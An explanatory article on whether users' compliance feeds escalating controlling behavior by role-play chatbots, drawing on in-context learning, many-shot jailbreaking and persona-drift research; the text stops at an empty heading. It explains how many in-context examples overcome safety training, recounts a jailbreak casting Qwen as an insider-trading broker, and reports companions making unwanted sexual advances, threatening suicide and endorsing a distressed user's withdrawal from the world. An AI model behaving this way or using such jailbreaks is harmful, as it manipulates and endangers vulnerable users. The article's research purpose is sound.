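# Feedback loops between user compliance and escalating model behavior in role-play

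## What the loop is and when it matters

In role-play with a chatbot, a person and a large language model (a program trained to continue text) write a scene together as a conversation. The person speaks as themselves or as an invented figure, and the model plays a character, such as a boyfriend, a crime boss, a classmate or a prince. On Character.AI, one of the largest platforms of this kind, users create characters by supplying a name, a greeting and, optionally, a longer description, and can then publish them for others to talk to. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues put the platform at over 20 million active users and 18 million characters in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

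Some role-play characters give orders. For example, a jealous partner asks where the user is going, the user answers, and the next message demands more. The feedback loop is the possibility that the user's compliance helps cause this escalation, with each act of compliance leading to a larger demand.

A *turn* is one message, from either the user or the model. A *persona* is the character a model is currently acting as, including the polite default assistant as well as a role such as a mafia boss. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the default assistant as "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places the assistant among 275 other roles and sorts replies by how completely the model took on the role, from full role-play with no mention of being an AI, through partial role-play, to none.

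*User compliance* means that the user obeys the character's demands or accepts its assertions. *Reciprocity* means that the user answers in the same tone and at the same intensity, whether or not the character demanded anything. The two often occur together, but a user can comply with a flat "fine" or shout back at a jealous character without giving in to it. Models match tone as well. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an analysis of conversations with companion chatbots, the chatbot's emotional scores rose and fell with the user's on every emotion measured. *Escalation* refers only to the model's side of the conversation and means that its replies become more controlling, sexual, violent or detached from reality over successive turns.

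### What the model reads before each reply

A language model generates each reply from the text it receives with that request, called its *context*, and keeps no memory of the scene between requests. OpenAI's developer guide *conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so an application continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again, including the model's own. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same process for the Claude models. The input at each step contains the whole conversation so far plus the new user message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input.

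When a character demands something and the user agrees, the text the model uses to write its next reply includes both the demand and the agreement. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this text can change the character. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, given all the words before it. At the start of a scene, those words are mostly a short description of the character. As the conversation grows, it extends or overwrites that description, and the role changes accordingly. A user can therefore steer the character "deliberately or unwittingly" into a part its designers never intended.

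How long an old demand remains available to the model depends on the product. Anthropic's current larger models accept up to a million tokens (word fragments), enough for several novels. But some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages once the context window is full, and others replace them with a summary.

### A worked example

The following scene is invented. Ruth is thirty-four and is playing opposite Stefan, a character whose description calls him devoted and jealous.

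Ruth mentions that she is meeting friends for dinner (turn 1). Stefan asks her to text him before she leaves, so that he knows she is safe (turn 2). She agrees (turn 3). Stefan thanks her and makes it a rule that she text him before she leaves and again when she arrives, every time she goes out (turn 4). She promises (turn 5). He asks who will be at dinner and tells her to check with him before accepting invitations from now on (turn 6). "All right," she writes. "Can I go tonight?" (turn 7). Stefan says no and instructs her to tell her friends she is ill and spend the evening with him (turn 8).

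Only the degree of control escalates here, and each step is small. A request about one evening becomes a standing rule, then a claim over future invitations, then a refusal. The exchange contains no sex, violence or insults. By turn 8, the context contains three earlier demands, and the user gave in to each one.

In another version of the exchange, turns 1 and 2 are the same, but Ruth objects in turn 3. She writes that she won't report her movements and will tell him about the dinner tomorrow. Stefan replies that he only worries about her (turn 4). She asks him to drop it (turn 5), and he wishes her a good evening and asks what she will order (turn 6).

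Real characters do not always produce that ending, though the loop would lead us to expect it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman told her companion, a character another user had based on a figure from a novel, that she was going to put on a dress and go to a party. He told her to change her clothes because the dress would attract attention. When she later tried to end the relationship, he threatened suicide, which was the most extreme message in her account.

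Giving in did not reliably stop the behavior either. Another participant's companion acted jealous when it learned she had a boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". The companion reacted slightly better to this. Later, when she travelled to the boyfriend's city, it messaged her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Both accounts have several possible explanations, and neither shows what the character would have written if the user had answered differently.

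### Who wants the escalation

The same eight turns can be a success, an accident or an intrusion, depending on what Ruth came for.

The user may want a more intense story, as many users do. Kieserman and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters on Character.AI and compared them with a random sample of 1,000.

| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
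|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

Possessive attachment is twice as common among the popular characters as among characters in general. This does not prove that possessiveness attracts users, and the descriptions record only what creators wanted, which may differ from what the model wrote. But the researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform, and complaints that the characters were too tame sexually were far more common than complaints that they went too far. One user missed a favorite character who used to be adventurous and now never took the initiative. A user like this would be disappointed if Stefan never tightened the rules.

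Ruth may also become more involved than she intended. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), an interview study, only one participant had set out to date an AI. Others began with playful or practical exchanges that gradually became personal; one woman asked for workout advice, then talked about her unhappy marriage, and eventually began a romance with the AI. Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) described acting at first like film directors, rewriting or regenerating any reply that did not suit the plot. As they grew attached, that attitude often gave way to concern for the character, and one participant felt that abandoning their AI partner would be irresponsible. A user who feels responsible for Stefan's feelings can still stop the scene at turn 6, but will find it harder than one who thinks like a director.

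Alternatively, Ruth may never have wanted any of it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user had set a character up as a parent and reported that it kept turning the relationship sexual. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyzes reviews of the companion app Replika, including similar complaints from people who had selected a platonic or family relationship. Some had repeatedly marked the messages as unwelcome, but the advances continued. The reviews go back to a period when Replika's sexual behavior was in the news, so they are weak evidence about current products, but they do show that escalation can occur without the user's compliance.

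People move between these positions, so a user's agreement early in a conversation is a poor guide to what they want forty turns later. The woman with the possessive companion, for example, thought he was a gentleman at first and did not know the book he came from.

### When orders leave the story

Deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and neither is enjoying a scene in which someone else is in charge. Larva and Rantala (2024), in *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, distinguish consensual dominance play from violence because the partners usually plan it, disclose their limits beforehand, and often agree on a safe-word that stops everything at once. They cite a Dutch comparison of 902 practitioners with 432 other people, which found no link with psychological problems and, on several measures, better well-being among the practitioners. The data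 are correlational, so they cannot show that the practice caused the difference. Psychiatric classification has also moved toward separating consensual practice from coercion. *A brief unstructured literature review on the history of paraphilias* recounts that the World Health Organization's current manual, ICD-11, dropped sadomasochism as a diagnosis and added a separate one for coercive sexual sadism.

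Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible position in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of AI assistants. They note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority, and that children and patients defer for good reasons. In their view, deference does damage when it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The danger is greater where informed consent or safeguards are missing.

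In Ruth's case, the eight turns don't show whether the dinner is real. If it is part of the story, Stefan's "no" does her no harm and may be the best line of the evening. If it is real, the same line has cancelled plans with friends who never agreed to take part in a game. Ruth said "all right" in turn 7 as part of the story, so it would be a mistake for the model to read it as consent to have her Friday evenings managed. The text alone gives the model little help in avoiding that mistake.

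The boundary between fiction and real action is also easier to cross than it sounds. The party and the dress in Chen and Hiniker's interviews were apparently real. Another of their participants sent her companion a photo while travelling, and it recommended a nearby restaurant that it claimed to know from a business trip. She looked for the restaurant and found it. That was harmless, but the mechanism is the same: a line of fiction is followed by a real action. It is more worrying in the cases Sharma and colleagues found, where users asked an AI for permission over daily routines, money and physical safety.

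A human partner who hears the safe-word knows the game is over, but a chatbot receives "stop" as more text in the same conversation. It may interpret the word as dialogue from a reluctant character unless its training or the surrounding software treats it differently.

### The causal claim and its rivals

To test whether compliance itself makes the next reply more extreme, a researcher can freeze the conversation after turn 2, when Stefan has asked for his text, and write several versions of Ruth's turn 3. The model then produces turn 4 many times for each version, and the researcher scores how controlling the replies are. If compliance drives escalation, replies after "yes" should score higher on average than replies after a neutral message, such as a remark about the restaurant.

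Testing for a loop requires comparing the model's replies after the user agrees, objects, or says something neutral, such as small talk. If replies are harsher after agreement than after an objection, but no harsher than after small talk, then objecting to the model makes its replies milder and agreeing has no effect. The test also needs to control for tone, because a warm "of course, I love that you care" both complies and returns the character's affection, while a flat "fine" only complies. The loop continues only if the user agrees in turn 5 to the model's harsher demand in turn 4.

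Three other explanations would produce the same eight turns.

One explanation is genre. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model draws on the stock plots in its training text, so a love triangle in the prompt tends to bring out a rejected lover. In the stock possessive-boyfriend plot, the boyfriend's behavior gets worse as the story goes on. Many character descriptions also call for possessiveness from the start. One popular character's description includes the words "Clingy" and "Obsessive". If genre explains the escalation, we would expect Stefan to tighten the rules whatever Ruth writes, and to stop once his description is rewritten as easygoing.

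Another explanation is that the user asks for the escalation, openly or indirectly. Indirect requests are a problem for research because logs can miss them. A user who regenerates a reply until the character is jealous enough has chosen the escalation, but a log that keeps only the final version will show an obedient user and a character whose behavior steadily worsens. Some Character.AI users suspect each other of prompting such behavior. When one user reported an aggressive character, another asked what they had done to make it act that way.

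The last rival explanation is that the model escalates regardless of what the user does. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that proposed, flirted or climbed into bed unprompted. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of chats in which people developed false beliefs, offers statistical support. It found that the chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest and steadiest influence on what it wrote, while the human's influence was weaker on average and intermittent. Those chats were not role-play, but if the pattern carries over, Ruth's "yes" affects what Stefan says next less than his own last demand does.

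*ANIMASK* (2026) provides evidence against this. It had language models play characters from books and scripts in simulated story worlds. In about three out of four choices, the model's default action was already one the persona allowed. When they differed, the model's default was more cautious than the persona. A model with a built-in pull toward extremes should have been less cautious. However, the characters interacted only with one another, with no human user to please or obey.

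## How earlier turns teach the model what comes next

Ruth's agreement in turn 3 can affect what Stefan writes in turn 4 only by changing the probabilities the model uses to choose its next words. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout the chat. *In-context learning* is a change in the model's behavior caused by the text in its context, with no change to its weights.

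Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with GPT-3, an early large language model, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The prompt contained the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then broke off after "Marie Curie was". That fragment alone could continue in many ways, such as "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". After the two complete sentences, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Each complete sentence is a *shot*, one example of a behavior in the context.

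In a conversation, the model's own replies stay in the context, so each one can act as a shot for the replies after it.

### Working out what kind of text this is

Xie and colleagues trace in-context learning to the documents models train on. A biography usually stays a biography to the end, so a model predicts its later sentences better if it has inferred from the earlier ones what kind of document it is continuing, which the researchers call a concept. The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the text so far. As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the concept that fits them best. To test this, the researchers trained small models on artificial documents, each generated from one hidden concept. These models learned from examples in their context, and did so better when the examples were longer or more numerous.

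For Ruth's scene, suppose there are only two concepts: text in which a controlling character speaks, and text in which a helpful assistant speaks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

log [P(controlling | turns) / P(assistant | turns)] = log [P(controlling) / P(assistant)] + Σ log [P(turn i | controlling, earlier turns) / P(turn i | assistant, earlier turns)]

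The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the character is controlling rather than an assistant, after the model has read the turns. The first term on the right is the prior, the log odds before any turn. Each turn adds the log of its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of that turn if the character is controlling, divided by its probability if the character is an assistant. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

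In an illustrative case, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and every turn has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each turn adds the same amount to the log odds, which doubles the odds. After five turns the odds are 32 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. After ten turns the probability is just over 50%, and after fifteen it is about 97%. Although every turn carries the same weight, a reader of the chat would notice little for the first five turns and then a rapid change around the tenth.

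Ruth's messages count in this sum as well as Stefan's. In turn 7 she asks, "Can I go tonight?" People rarely ask an assistant for permission to see their friends, but characters in stories about controlling partners often do. The question is therefore more probable under the controlling concept, and it raises the odds that the next line belongs to a controlling character. On this account, an obedient reply has this effect because it is the sort of line that appears in such stories, even if it doesn't reward the model.

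A refusal may also raise the odds that the model treats the conversation as a story about a controlling partner. "I won't report my movements" is an odd thing to tell an assistant, but such stories contain plenty of lines like it. If the line is more likely in those stories than in ordinary assistant conversations, its ratio is above 1 and it raises the odds. A question about the restaurant's menu fits either kind of text, so it would barely change them. A refusal that raises the odds would be consistent with one account in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, in which a companion sent its most extreme message when the user tried to leave, although one account cannot establish the cause.

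The ratio for each turn also depends on the earlier turns. Once Ruth has agreed in turn 3, her promise in turn 5 is unsurprising under either concept, so its ratio is closer to 1 and it adds less evidence than an independent turn would. Xie and colleagues handled this dependence in their proof by assuming that a separator, such as a line break, stands between examples. This let them treat the examples as nearly independent, with a limited error for each. A scene has no such breaks because every line answers the one before it, so ten turns is a fast case and other scenes may take longer.

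### Tests of the inference account

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) adds a discount for accumulating evidence to the formula. The evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), which is slower than N itself. If α is 0.5 and Ruth's first turn still doubles the odds, the model reaches even odds after about 100 turns instead of ten. Starting from odds of 1 to 10 would reduce that to about eleven turns, so the prior matters a great deal. A character description that calls Stefan jealous raises the prior, so it could replace dozens of turns of evidence.

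The researchers tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They filled its context with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning, and measured how probable the next fitting answer became. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. It predicted the number of examples needed for the model to adopt the persona almost as well. Altering the model's internal activations changed that number, much as a different prior would. However, every answer in these contexts fitted the persona, whereas a real scene mixes demands with jokes, apologies and small talk.

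A model can also get better at predicting in-character text as it reads more of it. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had a larger Llama model answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then read each answer under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. The opening words were two to three times as surprising (that is, improbable) under this instruction as under the role's own, but the gap narrowed over the first 80 tokens, roughly a paragraph. G. suggests that the model was shifting from the assistant to the role as evidence accumulated, but calls this speculative. The model could instead have been picking up vocabulary and rhythm without inferring anything about the speaker.

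The formula as a whole is open to a similar doubt. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve and three non-Bayesian curves to seven models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Most differences in accuracy between the curves were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve did better on small models trained on artificial data, where it gave the best forecast of the whole curve from its first 5%. The researchers conclude that the behavior of real models is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they do not claim to have proved that models carry it out.

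### How the effect grows with many examples

One of the competing curves comes from an earlier safety study. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how examples of undesirable behavior in the context changed the probability of more such behavior, using models of that time such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. The probability p followed a power law in the number of shots n:

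−log p = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the level of the curve, and a higher level means a less probable reply. The exponent α sets the slope, which is how quickly extra examples take effect. K is the part that remains no matter how many examples are added. With C = 5, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one shot gives −log p = 5, so p is about 0.007. At 16 shots, the right side falls to 5/4 and p rises to about 0.29. At 256 shots, it falls to 5/16 and p rises to about 0.73. The table compares this curve with two altered versions, and all the numbers are illustrative.

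| Shots | C = 5, α = 0.5 | Higher level (C = 10, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 5, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, followed the same form. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that both cases involve ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove the unwanted effect without damaging a model's ability to follow a user's examples.

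They also tracked the curve during further training, using supervised learning (the model imitates good replies) and reinforcement learning (the model's replies earn rewards). Both methods raised the curve's level but left its slope largely unchanged, even when the training data included examples of the problem. This can mislead a developer. In the middle column, the behavior has almost vanished at one shot, but four times as many shots bring it back to its old probability. Only the flatter slope in the right-hand column keeps it rare in a long context.

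Arora and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. The training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples still overcame the lower prior. In Ruth's case, training that cut the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would delay the point of even odds from turn ten to turn twenty. That delay would help much more in a short chat than with a companion someone talks to every night.

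More recent work shows that the slope varies widely. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits the same kind of power law to harmless tasks for video models, and on one of its curves the error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled. In the first column of the table, each doubling cuts −log p by 29%. The two quantities are different, but the comparison suggests that the worked example is steep. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a study of prediction from tables of data, going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, and it got worse between 64 and 512. GPT-5-mini gained 4.7%. These results show that more examples don't always help a model learn, but they don't rule out a strong effect in role-play, because a character such as a jealous boyfriend is probably easier to pick up from context than a statistical pattern in a table.

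### Models reinforce their own output

A model can also supply the examples itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied the simplest case, a model that gets stuck repeating a sentence. They placed the same sentence in the context up to 100 times and measured the probability of its words at each repetition. After one repetition, more than 90% of the words became more probable. The probability kept rising with more repetitions until it leveled off.

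The probability of a sentence rose faster and higher if the sentence was initially more probable. This matters because a model's own sentences are usually probable, especially when the software always picks the most likely next word. Choosing words with some randomness, as many chat products do, may weaken the loop. The model in these experiments was also small by current standards and had trained only on Wikipedia articles.

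The effect seems to depend on what a model has learned. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) describes a model trained on text without repetitive patterns. The model sometimes reused an earlier sentence, but repetition did not make further repetition more likely, and the model did not get stuck repeating itself.

Repetition alone does not explain escalation, however. If the model only copied turn 2, Stefan would keep asking Ruth to text him before dinner for the rest of the evening. Newer experiments come closer to role-play because they change the model's earlier replies and measure the effect on its later behavior.

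In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. They then planted wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

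Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than produce the most likely continuation, and the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. It is unclear whether a model playing Stefan would be protected in the same way. A running total has a correct value that the model can recompute, but a model that keeps a character jealous is arguably doing the task well.

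The effect of earlier replies also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models that read either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Under an over-specified prompt, a model that gave one bare acknowledgment became more likely to give another. Under that prompt, quality fell within the first ten turns and never recovered when models read their own replies, but stayed level for all 36 turns when they read correct ones. Under less detailed prompts, whose replies the models read made no difference.

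In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took nearly 3,000 finished conversations in which a user revealed a task, such as a coding or math problem, piece by piece. They replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

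The average effect is small, but the effects in particular conversations can be large. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the final answer. On a subset, they checked that the gain exceeded what rerunning the model would produce. If role-play works similarly, a single line could matter more than all the others, perhaps the one in turn 4 where Stefan makes a request into a rule. However, the method keeps the user's messages fixed, so it cannot show how Ruth would have answered a milder Stefan.

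*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that leaving out the model's earlier replies in everyday chats often has little effect on response quality, partly because many follow-up questions contain all the instructions a model needs. Role-play is probably an exception, since half of the story is in the model's own lines.

### Why a role-play is not a list of examples

The researchers supplied the examples in the many-shot experiments, but in Ruth's scene the model wrote half of the turns itself, which changes the value of those turns as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice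 as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, when the true chance is one half. The paper calls this self-delusion. Its remedy is for the model to count only what comes from outside itself as evidence about the hidden facts.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) extends the argument to language models, which can treat their own earlier words as evidence about things they cannot observe. The model may have picked Stefan's request in turn 2 by chance from several plausible lines, but by turn 4 the request counts as a sign that he was controlling all along. If only Ruth's turns counted in the worked example, reaching even odds would take twenty turns instead of ten.

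But this mistake alone doesn't push a conversation toward control on average. Suppose the character is equally likely to be controlling or an assistant, and that a controlling character would make a demand 80% of the time and an assistant 20% of the time. The model then makes a demand half the time. The probability that the character is controlling rises to 80% if it does and falls to 20% if it doesn't, so the average stays at 50%. A model that reads its own text this way will settle into one character or the other at random, and with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for a controlling character, it would nearly always settle into the assistant. A steady trend toward control needs another cause. The model might copy its own lines more than the evidence warrants, as it does with repeated sentences, the plot might escalate by itself, or the user's replies might raise the odds of a controlling character.

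Another difference is that Stefan's demands get larger, while the curve that Arora and colleagues use assumes identical examples. A rising series suggests a different pair of concepts, a story that keeps intensifying and one that stays level. Each larger demand is evidence for the intensifying story, in which the most probable next line is a demand bigger than any so far. In-context learning could therefore produce turn 8's outright refusal to let Ruth go out, even though no earlier turn contains one. None of the experiments described here used examples that rise in intensity, so this explanation rests on reasoning alone.

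Finally, Ruth answers every demand, whereas no one reacts to the examples in a list. Her replies could work as approval. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues gave models a numerical score after each attempt at a task, then asked them to try again with all the earlier attempts and scores in the context. The attempts improved as this record grew, even when the same model had produced the scores. Whether a model uses a user's agreement in the same way remains an open question, because "I promise" is not a numerical score and Stefan has no set task.

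Approval and genre evidence lead to different predictions about refusal. If Ruth's "yes" works like a high score, her "no" should work like a low one and make Stefan milder. If her "yes" matters because it fits a story about a controlling partner, her "no" may fit that story just as well, and she could calm him more by asking what he thinks of the menu than by arguing.

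## How the model drifts away from its usual character

A question about the menu may bring out a milder Stefan, or it may bring back the polite assistant that most models play by default. In models whose weights are public, researchers can partly tell these outcomes apart by measuring how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual one.

*Persona drift* is a model's gradual movement away from the persona set by its training or instructions. A model playing Stefan has two such personas, the assistant its developers trained and the jealous boyfriend in the character description, and it can move toward one as it drifts from the other.

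### Measuring distance from the assistant

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar content tends to lie close together. *The Assistant Axis* located the assistant character in that space for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

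The researchers told each model to play the 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked it 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. With five versions of the instructions, each role produced 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded those that did not take on the role, averaged the activations over the rest, role by role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

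axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles

A reply's *projection* is a number that measures how far its activation lies along this direction. To compute it, one scales the axis to length 1, multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the axis, and adds up the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the assistant averaged (6, 2) and the roles averaged (2, 2). The axis would then point along the first number alone. A reply with the activation (5, 9) would have a projection of 5, close to the assistant's 6, and the 9 would not affect it. In a real model, much of the variation in activations likewise has little effect on the projection. The main dimensions on which the roles differ explain only 19% to 34% of the variation across ordinary chat replies, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

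A separate analysis found the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the assistant. In all three models, this direction was close to the axis, with reviewers and consultants at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge. A jealous lover would probably be far from the assistant, since "romantic" was among the five most distant roles for Gemma, and "narcissist" was among the roles least like the assistant for both Gemma and Llama.

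Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen when told to be a debugger. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Under a stronger push, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a related result from splitting activations into separate features. Some features that lead a model to tell a story also shift it from the assistant toward a role-play character, which suggests that storytelling and role-play share some internal mechanisms. That would fit the genre explanation of Stefan's behavior.

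### Which conversations move the model

In a study of drift, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user in conversations with three open models, which received no instructions about who to be. Each of the four domains had five invented users with 20 topics each, making 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

The models moved only slightly in coding and writing help, staying within the assistant's range, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users.

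None of the four domains was role-play, but the effects of individual messages offer some guidance. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to its usual assistant character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. A romance with a companion character combines at least two of these.

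The researchers also built a few longer conversations to see where drift could lead. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model first described its goal as providing assistance, but later wrote that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the model as gradually positioning itself as a romantic companion. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. In another conversation, Qwen told a user who had sworn off all other company, "I will be with you forever". Nobody had assigned either model a companion role, whereas Stefan starts in one.

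A language model played the user in nearly all of this work, and simulated users may give in, object or change the subject more or less often than people do. The three models were not frontier models when the study appeared in January 2026, and they replied without writing out any reasoning first.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 57 long, real sessions between people and coding agents, rather than on role-play. The researchers stopped each session at several points and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, models typically replied that they had no preferences. After a long session, some models picked Python. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers subtracted the score after a real session from the score after meaningless filler of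 the same length.

In tests from September 2026, this gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily drift less. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain, because scores from five judge models differed on whether the average gap for one of the main test models was positive. The scores were broadly consistent on which models drifted more.

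Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Shuffling a session, or substituting an unrelated one, produced about the same shift. Drift caused by a feedback loop should grow over time and depend on the order of events, and this drift did neither. The model seems to have picked up a tone from the kind of text it was reading. In role-play, Stefan might similarly change sharply in his first few messages and then stay much the same.

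Ding and colleagues measured tone, which does not always change together with activations. When they pushed Qwen's activations back toward the assistant after a coding session, its projection recovered but its usual tone did not. The axis also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the directions for other languages with the English one. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 for those with little. A threshold set on English conversations could therefore be inaccurate for role-play in a language with less training text.

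### Distance from the assistant is not harm

A model can leave the assistant persona and still behave well. To measure how closely leaving the persona is linked to harmful answers, *The Assistant Axis* paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. It then followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the correlation).

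Much of the remaining variation depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies close to the assistant character very rarely led to harm, whatever role the model was told to play. The researchers conclude that moving away from that character makes harmful traits possible but not certain.

Stefan's description therefore matters as well as his distance from the assistant. An easygoing boyfriend may be just as far from the assistant as a jealous one, and a monitor that measured only the projection could not tell them apart. The experiment's requests also involved plainly harmful acts, often crimes. A character could refuse to help with ransomware and still forbid Ruth to see her friends, so the correlation may not carry over to controlling behavior.

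### Can the user pull the model back?

If drift had strong momentum, a user who wanted to calm a scene at turn 8 would have to counteract the effect of turns 1 to 7. The researchers tested for momentum by converting about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and using these to predict the projection of the reply that followed. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

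The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the model's previous position poorly, with an R² of 0.10. The researchers take this to mean that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before.

That reading is encouraging for users, but the low R² for the change in position complicates it. If each message influenced the model's next position but was unrelated to its previous one, and if successive positions were independent, the R² for the change would be half the R² for the position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. The measured value is much lower, probably because the user's message also reflects where the model already was. People answer an emotional reply with an emotional message, and the next reply then lands in the same place. The researchers note that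 each message depends on the conversation before it. The model could therefore stay far from its assistant character because the user keeps answering in kind, even if it has little tendency to stay there on its own.

The best example of a user breaking this pattern comes from a conversation that began with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who enables insider trading. Qwen's projection fell as it answered unethical requests, and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, raised it. After enough of these, Qwen was back in the assistant's range, although the instruction to play the broker was still in its context. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns,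 though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

This was one conversation, and Qwen may simply have been more inclined to refuse the request for a fake passport. Still, it suggests that Ruth could try asking Stefan something like how long to cook risotto, which calls for the sort of answer an assistant gives. She might need to ask several such questions, since Qwen did not return to the assistant character after one. Asking Stefan why he gets so jealous, even to calm him, may take the model deeper into the role because it prompts the model to invent a wounded past.

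If Ruth enjoys the story and only wants Stefan to stop giving orders, a reply from the polite assistant ends the scene she came for. Activation capping, the paper's method of keeping a model close to its assistant character while it writes, has the same drawback.

### When the character's instructions fade

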